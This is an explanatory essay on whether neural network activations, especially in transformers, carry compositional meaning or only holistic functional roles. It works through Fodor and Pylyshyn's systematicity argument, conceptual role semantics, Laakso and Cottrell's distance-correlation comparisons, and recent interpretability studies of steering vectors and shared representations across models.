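# Whether neural network activations encode compositional meaning or only holistic functional roles

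## What it would mean for an activation to have semantic structure

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its output from them. Philosophers of mind and AI researchers ask what kind of meaning these activations carry. On one view, an activation that represents the thought that cats chase dogs has parts that stand for cats, chasing and dogs, arranged in a definite way, like the words in the English sentence. On the other view, only the whole activation has meaning, and it gets that meaning from what causes it and how it affects the rest of the network. The dispute took its present shape in the 1980s, when cognitive scientists argued over whether neural networks could explain human thought.

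### Activations in a transformer

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 has twelve layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers. Each layer computes an update for every position in the text and adds it to the vector already there. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Most research on meaning in language models examines activations of this kind, the values of the residual stream at one position after one layer.

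Information moves between positions by a mechanism called attention, which Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, explain for readers outside computer science. At each position the network multiplies the vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. The query corresponds roughly to the information that the position needs (a verb's direct object, for instance), the key to the information that a position has on offer, and the value to the content that will travel if the two match. The network measures the match between each query and each key by their dot product, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

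Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values for all positions, and d is the length of a query or key. The residual stream at one position can get information about the words at other positions only through this step. For example, it lets the vector at "dogs" in "cats chase dogs" carry information about the cats and the chasing. Training, rather than an engineer, determines what goes into the queries, keys and values by adjusting the matrices that produce them until the network gets better at predicting the next token.

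A transformer has one obvious kind of structure because it receives text as tokens and keeps a separate vector for each one. It is harder to tell whether a single vector, such as the one at "dogs" in a middle layer, has structure of its own, since the design does not reserve its first hundred entries for the subject of the sentence and the next hundred for the verb.

### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the physical or numerical state that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. In the sentence "cats chase dogs", the thirteen letters are part of the vehicle, and cats chasing dogs is the content. In a network, the vehicle might be a whole activation, a single unit or a direction in the space of possible activations. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* applies the distinction to interpretability,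 the study of how trained networks work inside, and finds that researchers there use the word "feature" for both vehicle and content, so it can mean either a curve detector inside the network or the curve in the picture. What a model represents and which part of the model does the representing are separate questions that may call for different methods.

The content of a complete thought is a proposition, which is true under some conditions and false under others. According to *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers agree on little about propositions beyond that. The proposition that cats chase dogs can be true or false, but cats and chasing cannot.

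A representation has constituents if some of its parts have contents of their own and can recur with those contents in other representations. In the sentence "the cat slept and the dog barked", for example, the clause "the dog barked" is a constituent, while the string "slept and the dog" is just a run of neighbouring words. A representation's content is compositional when it is determined by the contents of its constituents and their arrangement. Pagin and Westerståhl's *Compositionality II* states this principle for language in nearly the same words. Arrangement matters because "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same constituents but different truth conditions.

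*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's 1988 critique of neural networks, warns against two easy mistakes that lead people to see constituents in a network where there are none. The first is to treat the parts of an activation as parts of its meaning. An activation with 768 entries has 768 parts, but a code spread over many units can still be atomic in meaning, because the single entries may represent nothing. The second is to treat the properties that define a concept as its constituents. Suppose a network represents a cup by a set of smaller features, one of which stands for having a handle. That feature helps define what a cup is, but it is not part of the thought about cups in the way that "Mary" is part of "John loves Mary", just as the phrase "is an unmarried man" is not part of the phrase "is a bachelor". So even a complete list of the properties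 that an activation records, such as furry, animal and plural, would not show whether the activation also records who chases whom.

### The argument of 1988

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with networks of simple units instead of rules that operate on symbols. Their argument begins with two facts about thought, its productivity and its systematicity. Thought is productive because a person can in principle think indefinitely many thoughts (about John's daughter, John's daughter's daughter, and so on), although memory and lifespan limit how many they can think in practice. Connectionists rejected this idealisation, so Fodor and Pylyshyn put more weight on systematicity, which doesn't depend on it. Thought is systematic because anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. A person who had learned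 English from a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have such gaps, and Fodor and Pylyshyn expected the same of animals. If an animal can learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle, they thought, it can also learn to pick the one with the triangle larger than the square.

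Inference has the same regularity. Anyone who can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" and from a version with four names can also infer it from a version with three.

Constituents explain why a mind that can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. If the first thought contains representations of John, of loving and of the girl, the mind already has everything it needs for the second. This explanation works only if the parts keep the same content in different thoughts. For example, if turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris, but the inference would fail if "slower than" changed its meaning between turtles and rabbits. Words in idioms don't keep their usual content, so knowing "kicked" and "bucket" does not help a learner understand "kicked the bucket".

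Two simple machines can both get from "A and B" to "A". The first writes symbols on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. The symbol for the premise contains the symbol for the conclusion, and the same operation works on any conjunction. The second is a network in which a node labeled "A and B" excites a node labeled "A". Only the first node's label contains the letter A. The node itself has no parts, and removing the labels would not change how the network runs. A network of this sort can have a node for "John loves the girl" and none for "the girl loves John", and nothing about networks as such makes that unlikely.

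Fodor and Pylyshyn found that a network can't distinguish some two-clause sentences if it uses features that combine a thing with the position it occupies. Such a network would represent "John loves Mary" with three features: John-as-agent (the one who acts), loving, and Mary-as-patient (the one acted upon). But it would represent "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" with the same features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", since none of them records which woman is loved and which is hated. Richer features, such as one for being the lover of Mary, would remove the ambiguity, but the network would then need roughly as many basic features as there are sentences. The features John-as-agent and John-as-patient are also unrelated except in spelling, so this scheme doesn't explain systematicity.

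Connectionists therefore face a dilemma. A network without constituents doesn't explain why thought is systematic, but a network with constituents and operations that respond to them is a symbol system, and the connectionist has only described the hardware it runs on.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry presents it, the first half of the argument grants that one can build a systematic network. But one can build an unsystematic network just as well, so the framework does not explain why every mind we meet is systematic. Critics replied that this standard is too strict. Robert Hadley observed that a programmer can write an unsystematic symbol system too. David Chalmers objected that the argument rests on properties all networks share, including those that everybody agrees can implement a symbol system, so it would prove that those are unsystematic as well. Russin and colleagues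 report both objections, and Chalmers's seems decisive against the argument as a proof about networks in general. It does not answer the weaker demand to explain what makes a particular network systematic, if it is.

The second half of the dilemma depends on what counts as a constituent. Fodor, in later work with Brian McLaughlin, required that the part be physically present whenever the whole is, as a word is present in a printed sentence. Paul Smolensky and other connectionists answered with vectors from which a suitable operation can recover the parts, even though no section of the vector is itself one of those parts. In *Language of Thought*, Aydede says these models were supposed to have a combinatorial syntax, and processes sensitive to it, without being classical. Aydede doubts that they are non-classical and treats such vectors as one more way to realise constituents physically. This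 classification matters little to someone who wants to know what is inside a language model. Even finding that a network "merely" implements a symbol system would be remarkable, because nobody designed it to be one.

### Two hypotheses, three questions

The compositional hypothesis is that a network's activations have constituents, in Smolensky's broad sense of parts that an operation can recover, and that these constituents and their arrangement determine what the activation represents. The holistic hypothesis is that an activation gets its content from its functional role, which is the whole pattern of its causes and effects in the network, and that it has no parts with contents of their own. Each hypothesis might be true of some activations and not others. Each also combines answers to three separate questions, and an activation could fit the compositional answer to one question and the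 holistic answer to another.

In 1988, the two sides disputed whether the vehicle has parts. *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (Porot and Mandelbaum, 2025) accordingly introduces the idea of a mental language as a thesis about the structure of mental representations.

It was hardly disputed that the content of a thought can have parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn grant in a footnote that everyone can regard the thought that P and Q as complex, with the thought that P among its parts, and still disagree about whether the state in the head is complex. Structure in the content does not guarantee structure in the vehicle, the internal state that carries the content. Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, regards the step from one to the other as a confusion and illustrates this with two imaginary thinkers. Mycroft has sentence-like structures in his brain, which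 a Martian philosopher programmed and then abandoned, and he does most of his thinking in an armchair. Marlowe has a network with no such structures, shaped by a linguistic upbringing and constant conversation. Both speak and reason well. Hurley's intuition is that Marlowe has the better claim to be a real thinker, and that the structure of his thoughts may come from the language around him. A language model has had much of Marlowe's linguistic upbringing, though little of his contact with the world, so its fluent handling of structured sentences does not show that its activations have parts. But the example only stipulates that Marlowe has no inner structure, and whether a network could learn to talk like him without it is an empirical question.

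Constituents could explain how "cats chase dogs" gets its meaning from "cats", "chase" and "dogs" without explaining why anything in the network means cats. Some theories explain this by causal links with actual cats, and others by functional role. Functional-role theorists disagree about how much of the role matters. Block's *Holism, Mental and Semantic* distinguishes holism, on which the whole web of beliefs fixes a content, from molecularism, on which a small part of the web does. A molecularist might say that the meaning of "chase" depends only on the belief that to chase is to try to catch. According to atomism, content does not depend on the web.

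The last question is independent of the first. Suppose a system has a vocabulary of a thousand words and keeps a list of a thousand numbers for each one, recording how strongly its inferences connect that word with every word in the vocabulary. It represents a sentence by joining the lists for the one who acts, the verb, and the one acted upon, in that order. The resulting vector of 3,000 numbers clearly has constituents, since swapping the first thousand entries with the last thousand turns "cats chase dogs" into "dogs chase cats". When the system learns that cats are afraid of cucumbers, the list for "cats" changes. If the holist is right and the connections in a word's list fix what the word means, the content of every sentence about cats changes too. The vector would then have separate parts even though the content of each part depends on a word's connections to the whole vocabulary.

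In such a system, parts also keep their contents from one sentence to the next, because at any given moment "cats" contributes the same list to every sentence. But that list can change over time, and it can differ between two systems with different beliefs. Whether compositionality and holism are compatible in real languages is less clear than this toy example suggests. Pagin notes that there are many reasons to accept each principle but that they seem to conflict, and Fodor used compositionality to argue against theories that identify meaning with functional role.

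A state can also lack parts without having a holistic meaning. An alarm that goes off when, and only when, cats chase dogs has a single state with no parts, and that state gets its content from a simple causal link to the world. So evidence about whether an activation has parts would not settle whether its meaning is holistic.

### Three tests

At least the first two questions can be investigated by measurement. Russin and colleagues illustrate the difference between compositional and holistic knowledge with a miniature language discussed by Gareth Evans, in which ten names and ten predicates form a hundred possible sentences. One speaker might know the twenty words and a rule for combining them, while another might know a hundred separate facts, one per sentence. Both would behave identically on those hundred sentences. We could distinguish them by examining how they process sentences internally,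 or by teaching them one sentence containing a new name and testing whether they understand that name with the other nine predicates. Both methods can also be applied to activations.

One test is whether each part of a sentence's meaning can be read from the activation separately. On the compositional hypothesis, one procedure should recover the chaser whatever the verb and object are, and another should recover the object. On the holistic hypothesis, the information may still be present, since the network can answer questions about the sentence, but extracting it should take something close to a separate procedure for every sentence. This test is weak on its own. Suppose we give each of Evans's hundred sentences a random vector with 768 entries. The vectors will almost certainly be linearly independent, so for any labels we choose, including the correct name for each sentence, some linear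 formula will produce them. A perfect score on the sentences used to fit the formula is therefore compatible with no structure at all, so the formula has to be scored on other sentences.

If the activation for "cats chase dogs" contains "cats" as a constituent, replacing that constituent with "horses" should make the network continue as though it had read "horses chase dogs". Asked who runs away, it should still answer "dogs". Other answers should change only where they depend on the chaser, such as whether the chasers purr. If the activation is holistic, we would expect the edit to also disturb the verb or the object, or to produce an activation that the rest of the network cannot use. Unlike reading the activation from outside, this test also examines how the network uses it. Fodor and Pylyshyn insisted that in a true symbol system the structure must cause the behaviour, and if replacing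 a part has no effect on the output, that part does not play this causal role.

**Predicting new combinations.** Let v(a, r, b) be the activation for "a r b". In the simplest compositional code it is a sum of one vector for each filled slot,

v(a, r, b) = s(a) + t(r) + u(b),

and then the difference between "cats chase dogs" and "horses chase dogs" must equal the difference between "cats follow snakes" and "horses follow snakes". With ten choices for each slot, thirty vectors determine a thousand activations. One can estimate the thirty from a fraction of the sentences and compare the predictions with the network's actual activations for the others. A network that stored its sentences as an unstructured list would give no such purchase: knowing 999 activations would say nothing about the last. Real networks are smoother than lists, and similar sentences tend to get similar activations, so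 a holist can expect approximate success as well. The compositional prediction has to beat what similarity alone would give.

The sum also has the weakness that Fodor and Pylyshyn found in features like John-as-agent, because nothing connects s(cats), the vector for cats as agents, with u(cats), the vector for cats as the ones acted upon. A stricter test is therefore to introduce an animal in only one slot and predict its vector in the other. A code passes this test by construction if it builds both vectors from a single vector for the animal, as tensor products do by multiplying that vector with one for the slot. A network should fail on some sentences, such as idioms. If the words of "the man kicked the bucket" perfectly predicted the sentence's activation in a story about a funeral, the activation would not reflect the idiom's meaning.

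## Holistic functional roles and whether networks can share them

According to the holistic hypothesis, an activation has no parts with contents of their own and gets its meaning from its functional role. This idea draws on conceptual role semantics, which the philosophers Gilbert Harman and Ned Block developed in the 1970s and 1980s. In that theory, a concept gets its meaning from its role in a person's thinking, which consists of what leads the person to apply it and what they go on to infer. For example, part of having the concept of a dog is being ready to infer from "Rover is a dog" that Rover is an animal. Harman extended the role to perception and action, and so to things outside the thinker, while Block kept it inside the head and treated reference separately.

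The theory appeals to people who think a word's meaning is more than the thing it refers to. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, yet someone can understand both phrases without knowing that. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, add the example of a postage stamp. A country could make its stamps of clear glass, or too small to see, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody considered such cases when learning the term, but we recognise them all as stamps because they have the right connections with payment, letters and delivery. When credit cards were introduced as a form of payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

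Piantadosi and Hill were responding to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who had argued that a model trained only on text can't learn meanings because it never encounters what the words refer to. They reply that if meaning is conceptual role, it depends on how a model's internal states relate to one another, and nobody can determine those relations from its architecture, training data or training objective. On this view, a model that assigns a high probability to people affixing stamps to letters so that someone will deliver them already has some of the role of "stamp". A model can learn such roles from text because human thinking produced the text, much as a person can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional aspect of a role, important for some concepts and not for others.

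Their evidence is that language models succeed at tasks that depend on relations among concepts, such as telling a coherent story, and that distances among word vectors match human judgments of similarity. This supports the claim that models capture many of the relations. It doesn't show that the models' states lack parts, since a model with separate constituents for stamps, letters and payment would pass the same tests. In one of their own examples, a symbol means "and" only if it combines with the symbols for "true" and "false" in the right way, so its role is to be a constituent.

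### Brown cows

*Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role* (Fodor and Lepore, 1991) argues that meanings can't be inferential roles, because meanings are compositional and inferential roles are not. The meaning of "brown cow" depends on the meanings of "brown" and "cow" and on the rule for joining an adjective to a noun. To a first approximation, the phrase applies to whatever is both brown and a cow. Some inferences from the phrase also come from its words. "Brown cow" implies "animal" because "cow" does, and it implies "not green" because "brown" does. But someone who believes that brown cows are dangerous will also infer "dangerous" from "brown cow", even if they think that cows in general are harmless and that brown things are too. This inference is part of the phrase's role for that person, so the role depends partly on a belief about brown cows, while the meaning depends only on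 the words and how they are combined.

Replacing inferences with degrees of belief, as the philosopher Hartry Field did, does not help. Suppose Ann believes that there are 1,000 cows and 1,000 brown things, that five of the cows are brown, and that those five are the only dangerous ones. She gives a 0.5 per cent probability that a given cow is dangerous, the same for a given brown thing, and 100 per cent for a brown cow. Ben accepts the same totals but thinks that the dangerous ones are five white cows and five brown bears. His probabilities for cows and for brown things match Ann's, but his probability for brown cows is zero. The probability for brown cows therefore cannot be calculated from the probabilities for cows and for brown things alone.

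One way to avoid this problem is to count only analytic inferences, those that hold by virtue of meaning, as part of an expression's meaning. The inference from "cow" to "animal" would then count, but the one from "brown cow" to "dangerous" would not. Analytic inferences compose because, by definition, a phrase inherits them from the meanings of its words. But W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that there is no principled line between truths of meaning and ordinary beliefs, and Fodor and Lepore agree. They conclude that three claims can't all be true: meaning is inferential role, languages are compositional, and there are no purely analytic truths. They regard compositionality as non-negotiable.

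Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, instead counts every inference as part of an expression's role, and uses rattling snakes as the example rather than brown cows. If the role of "snake" includes the inference to "dangerous if rattling", then the roles of "rattling" and "snake" do determine the role of "rattling snake". Each sentence has a pair of sets, one of the inferences that lead to it and one of the inferences that lead from it, and the value of a word is the collection of pairs for all the sentences that contain the word. One finds the value of "Water floats ships" by looking up that sentence in the value of "water". A similar answer applies to the case of Ann and Ben. The full role of "this cow is dangerous" includes its probability on the supposition that the cow is brown, which is 100 per cent for Ann and zero for Ben, so the two never had the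 same roles.

This meets the definition of compositionality, since a function does lead from the values of the words to the value of the sentence, but it does so by storing the answer for every sentence under every word. Evans's second speaker, who knows a hundred separate facts about a hundred sentences, could copy each fact onto the cards for its name and its predicate and be just as compositional. Block accepts this, and distinguishes semantic compositionality, which requires only such a function, from psychosemantic compositionality, which concerns how a person represents the meanings of words and uses them to form the meanings of sentences. Only the psychosemantic kind could explain why thought is systematic. So Fodor and Lepore have not refuted the theory that meaning is functional role, but the theory on its own doesn't explain how a finite brain or network understands a new sentence.

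Peter Pagin has also argued that holism and compositionality can be reconciled, by looking for a reasonable reading of holism that allows both. Pelletier's *Holism and Compositionality* has the opposite aim. Pelletier grants that a compatible reading is easy to find, because a function from parts to wholes can add any amount of new material as long as it gives the same result for the same parts in the same arrangement. He rejects such readings because they miss what theorists have been arguing about, which he takes to be the direction of explanation. Compositionalists explain the meanings of sentences by the meanings of words, while holists explain the meanings of words by the whole language. His model holist is Ferdinand de Saussure, who observed that French "mouton" covers both the animal and its meat, while English divides these between "sheep" and "mutton". Pelletier counts a language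 as holistic if every word gets its value from the words around it in the vocabulary, because its sentences then depend on the whole vocabulary too, even if the rules for combining words are simple.

The toy system in the last section, with its list of a thousand connections for each word, was holistic in this way and still had constituents. In a trained network, the two directions of explanation can also apply at different times. During training, every sentence that contains "cats" can change the vector the network stores for that word, so the explanation runs from the whole body of text to the part. When the trained network reads a new sentence, it builds the later activations from the stored vectors, so the explanation may run from part to whole. Pelletier is right that these are different claims, but a network can satisfy both.

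Suppose a network has learned from its training text that brown cows are dangerous. Its activation for "brown cow" might contain one component built from the two words and another that later layers add because of this belief. A sum of word vectors, fitted to the activations for many colour and animal pairs, would then predict most of them well but be less accurate for "brown cow". The size of that error would measure how much of the activation comes from the belief.

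### Comparing positions

If every inference a person accepts helps determine what their words mean, disagreement becomes hard to explain. Ann says that brown cows are dangerous and Ben denies it. If their different inferences give "brown", "cow" and "dangerous" different meanings, Ben has not denied what Ann said. By the same reasoning, nobody could change their mind, because the sentence they used to accept would no longer mean the same thing. Holists usually answer that meanings need only be similar enough. Pelletier objects that this is circular, because the only evidence that two people's meanings are similar enough is that the people understand each other, which is what the similarity was supposed to explain.

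An independent measure of similarity would remove the circularity, and Paul Churchland thought neural networks provide one. In his state-space semantics, an activation's meaning is its position in the space of all activations the network could produce, and nearby positions have similar meanings. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, discuss his example of a space for faces. Each dimension stands for a property such as nose width, each face is a point, and nearby points are faces that people find alike.

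They object that one can compare two positions only within the same space. Networks with different numbers of units have different spaces. Even if two networks are the same size, they may start from different random weights, so that the first unit of one has no particular relation to the first unit of the other. If the dimensions themselves have meanings, such as nose width, something has to supply those meanings. A position in another space would only raise the same question about that space's dimensions. A causal link to real noses would supply the meaning, but then it is unclear why the concept of a dog should not get its meaning from a causal link to dogs, without any space. So without some way to match the dimensions, no two systems would share a meaning or even have similar ones.

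Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answer that two networks can be compared without matching their dimensions, because on Churchland's view the distances between points carry the meaning. They give both networks the same m inputs, measure the distance between every pair of activations within each network, and correlate the two resulting lists of m(m − 1)/2 distances. Shifting, rotating or reflecting a space leaves its distances unchanged, and differences in scale do not affect the correlation.

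A small example shows how this works. Suppose network A has two units and responds to four words with these activations: cat (0, 0), dog (3, 0), rock (0, 4), brick (3, 4). Network B has three units and responds with cat (1, 1, 1), dog (1, 7, 1), rock (1, 1, 9), brick (1, 7, 9). Network C has two units and agrees with A on cat, dog and brick, but it puts rock at (1.5, 0), halfway between cat and dog, as though rocks were animals. Each network has six distances:

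| Pair | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| rock–brick | 3 | 6 | 4.27 |
| cat–rock | 4 | 8 | 1.5 |
| dog–brick | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| cat–brick | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| dog–rock | 5 | 10 | 1.5 |

The average distance in A is 4, so the deviations from the average are −1, −1, 0, 0, 1 and 1. In B the average is 8 and the deviations are −2, −2, 0, 0, 2 and 2. Multiplying the deviations pair by pair and adding the products gives 8. The squared deviations sum to 4 in A and 16 in B, so the correlation is 8 / √(4 × 16), which is exactly 1, even though the activations in A and B have different numbers of entries. The same calculation for A and C gives about −0.12.

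Laakso and Cottrell tried the method on networks that sorted colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They presented light measurements from 627 samples in four encodings, which they thought of as the sense organs of four species. The "real" encoding used twelve numbers between 0 and 1. A binary encoding wrote each of the twelve as eight binary digits, and a Gaussian encoding spread each over five units. The "sequential" encoding left out the light measurements and used only the three digits of the sample's place in the list. Because the list was ordered by colour, even these digits held some information about the category. They trained five networks on each encoding, each with three hidden units.

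For networks that shared an encoding, the distances between hidden activations correlated at more than 0.87. The correlations were above 0.8 across the real, binary and Gaussian encodings, and somewhat lower with the sequential encoding. The high correlations across encodings are weaker evidence than they seem, because some of the inputs were already similar before any network processed them. The real and Gaussian inputs had a correlation of nearly 1, and the binary inputs had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. Only the sequential inputs were almost unrelated to the rest, so only they provided a demanding test of whether networks can share functional roles.

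In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell used the sequential encoding and a fuller version of the real one, with 61 numbers, and varied the hidden layer from one unit to ten. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among the others, the average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.934 for each encoding, which is good evidence that the number of units doesn't matter. The hidden activations weren't just copies of the inputs, as their correlations with the inputs averaged only 0.23 and 0.33. But the correlation between networks with the real encoding and networks with the sequential one was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this to shorter training. That may be right, but their best evidence still concerns networks that share an encoding. All the networks had also learned the same five labels for the same samples, which guaranteed some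 similarity in how they grouped colours.

### Collateral information

Fodor and Lepore replied that Laakso and Cottrell show how to compare systems with different numbers of neurons, but not how to compare minds with different beliefs, which was the original puzzle. Each dimension of a network's activation space is the activity of one unit, while each dimension of a space of meanings is a property that a thinker takes things to have. Two people's concepts of Nebraska might differ only in that one person believes Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's space would then have a dimension that the second's lacks, and it is unclear how many such differences there can be before the concepts stop being similar.

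In philosophy, the problem of collateral information is that people learn different side facts about the same thing, and nothing marks which of these facts belong to its meaning. Calvo Garzón (2003), in *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge*, traces the problem to differences in people's histories. Fodor and Lepore give an extreme example. Two people agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one of them also thinks that rocks are more alive than turtles. Their concepts of rocks match perfectly on the dimensions they share, yet it would be odd to call the concepts similar.

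This example is a weaker objection to the method than it looks, because Laakso and Cottrell do not restrict the comparison to shared dimensions. If a network treats rocks as animals, its activation for "rock" moves closer to those for animals, and the distances change. In network C, a single disagreement of this kind reduced the correlation from 1 to about −0.12. But the correlation also depends on which other inputs are on the list. With only cat, dog and brick, A and C agree perfectly. With all 627 colour samples there are 196,251 distances, of which 626 involve any given sample, so moving one sample would affect only 0.3 per cent of them and might hardly change the result. The correlation measures how similar two whole spaces are over a chosen list of inputs, not how similar the two concepts of a rock are, and it gives no reason to prefer one list to another. Fodor and Lepore's question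 is therefore still open, even if the claim that no comparison is possible was too strong.

They also doubt that similar meanings can replace identical ones. Composition, they argue, requires "brown" to contribute the same thing to "brown dog" and "brown cat", and similarity doesn't carry over from parts to wholes. Cats are similar to leopards, since both are felines, and leopards are similar to explosions, since both are dangerous, but "cat" has nothing in common with "the explosion caused a lot of damage". This argument depends on switching from one kind of similarity to another halfway through, which can't happen with a single distance measure. If a sentence's activation is a sum of three word vectors, and each vector in one network lies within a distance ε of its counterpart in another after the two spaces have been aligned, the sums lie within 3ε of each other, so similar parts give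 similar wholes. This reply works only for codes that are sums or close to sums, so a defender of similar meanings has a reason to hope that activations do have parts.

Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, asked 125 people for short personal definitions of various concepts and used a language model to turn each definition into a vector. Some people's definitions were consistently further from everyone else's, and this accounted for a reliable share of the differences between people. However, the method puts all the definitions into one model's space, so it assumes the common set of dimensions that Fodor and Lepore say two minds lack.

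### From colour networks to language models

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a much broader claim, the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argued that models' representations converge as the models become larger and more capable, even when one model learns from images and another from text. Like Laakso and Cottrell, they compared the distances that different models put between the same items. They proposed that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of the reality behind the data, and named the hypothesis after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

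All these comparisons require knowing which activation in one network corresponds to which in the other. Later work removed this requirement. Piantadosi and Hill cite a 2017 method that lined up the word vectors of different languages well enough to translate, without prior information about which words had the same meaning. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues did something similar for embeddings, the single vectors that some models produce for whole passages of text. They learned to translate one model's embeddings into another's without using any passage that both models had encoded.

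Matching without labels is stronger evidence than a high correlation, because it works only if the whole pattern is irregular enough to give each point a unique place. In network A the four words form a rectangle, so swapping cat with dog and rock with brick leaves every distance the same, and nobody could tell from the distances alone which point was the cat. Block had noticed the same difficulty with analytic truths. "Cats are grown-up kittens" and "Dogs are grown-up puppies" have the same pattern, so such truths can't distinguish cats from dogs. The success of these methods shows that large collections of words and passages do have a sufficiently irregular pattern, and that different models learn much the same one.

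Researchers dispute how far the agreement extends. Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić re-examined the Platonic hypothesis in 2026 and found that larger networks can score higher on the usual measures of similarity simply because they are larger. After they corrected for this, most of the agreement about the overall shape of the space disappeared, but agreement about which items are near neighbours remained. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) suggest in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* that this is because models trained on similar data learn similar relationships, which shape the arrangement of their representations, while concepts that have little to do with each other can be placed anywhere in the space. They predict that distant but strongly related concepts will also show agreement once a method can separate them from the unrelated ones.

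If that is right, extreme holism, in which every relation between concepts matters equally, poorly describes what models share. They would share local patterns, which is closer to molecularism. But none of this work does much to address collateral information, because models trained on largely the same internet text pick up largely the same side facts. To test whether systems with different beliefs can share a meaning, someone would have to train models on texts with conflicting claims about rocks, for instance, and then check whether the models' other concepts still align.

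### What a shared pattern can mean

Even if two networks have exactly the same pattern of relations, it is a further question what the pattern is about. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised this problem for Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world and not its intrinsic qualities. We can give any four objects, such as a teapot, a ladder, a lake and a trumpet, the structure of network A by pairing each object with a word and defining one relation that holds between two objects when their words are 3 apart, another for 4 and another for 5. Since this works for any four objects, to say that *some* relations among them have this structure is to say only that there are four of them.

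Allowing only relations that matter independently, such as physical distance or similarity of colour, rules out the teapot and the ladder. But four villages at the corners of a rectangle three kilometres by four would still fit the pattern, and the pattern doesn't determine which relations to allow.

Patterns also recur inside a single model. Cowley and colleagues examined Gemma 2, an open model from Google with about two billion parameters. They computed a steering vector for each of 18 water words, such as "snow", "cool water" and "boiling water", and for each Celsius temperature from −20 to 110 degrees. Each vector is the average activation on texts about the concept minus the average on other texts, and adding it to the residual stream should make the model write about the concept. They then took differences between vectors, such as the difference between icy and boiling water and the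 corresponding one between 1 and 100 degrees. They measured how closely each difference matched the direction of every other difference in the same domain, and compared the results for water words with those for temperatures.

The rank correlation was 0.62. When Cowley and colleagues shuffled the labels, it averaged 0.31, and only one shuffle in twenty reached 0.41. The water words and the temperatures were arranged similarly but didn't share a "warmer" direction, since a step among the water words was almost perpendicular to the matching step among the temperatures. Two models with 32 billion parameters gave similar results, and so did three metaphors, including the one that treats arguments as wars. When they compared professions (doctor, patient and clinic against lawyer, client and law firm, for example), only two of ten pairs passed the test. The temperature vectors were also weak. Only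 40 per cent of the Celsius vectors at the layer with these results scored above 0.5 on a steering scale that ran to 2. With those reservations, they have shown that a model can contain roughly the same pattern twice, once for water and once for numbers. A holist can reply that further relations tell the two apart, since water is connected with rain and thirst and the number 100 with arithmetic. Those relations distinguish the two patterns but don't connect either of them to actual water.

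A structural correspondence is a mapping that preserves a pattern of relations. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) starts from the view that such a correspondence can help determine what a system represents. Many philosophers add that the system must use the correspondence. For example, rats have cells that become active in particular places, and cells for adjacent places excite each other. Many researchers think that rats use this correspondence to plan their routes. Williams divides the requirement of use into two conditions.

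The condition of causal sensitivity requires the system's processing to respond to the internal relations. Differences in colour between a brain's neurons might happen to mirror something in the world, but they would not meet this condition, because nothing in the brain responds to them. There is some evidence of causal sensitivity in language models. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that a model that answers "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of Poland adds a certain vector to its activation at some layers. When they added the same vector in a prompt about China, it pushed the answer towards Beijing. In 37 per cent of cases, however, adding the vector had no effect.

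The other condition, success relevance, is that the system must do better at its task the more closely its internal structure matches the structure in the world. Distances among a frog's neural states might happen to match distances among asteroids in another galaxy, and the frog's brain might be sensitive to those neural distances, but the match with the asteroids would have no bearing on how well the frog catches flies. For language models, it is harder to rule out that the relevant match is with text rather than the world. A model's activations for colour words partly mirror the similarities among the colours, but so does the way people use those words. The model's success may depend only on matching that usage, in which case the match with colour is a side effect.

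What counts as success for a model depends on its training. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed. "Warsaw" would now be the wrong answer to a question about capitals but still the right prediction of the next word. Williams argues that a model trained only to predict text has prediction as its task, while training on human ratings of honesty and helpfulness can give a model the task of getting the facts right. A pure predictor might still represent the facts as a step towards its predictions. To find out, Williams proposes rearranging a model's activations in two ways, one bringing them closer to the real pairs of countries and capitals and the other closer to the pairs most common in text, which may include Nigeria with Lagos and Australia with Sydney. The change that improves the model's performance more shows which correspondence the model uses.

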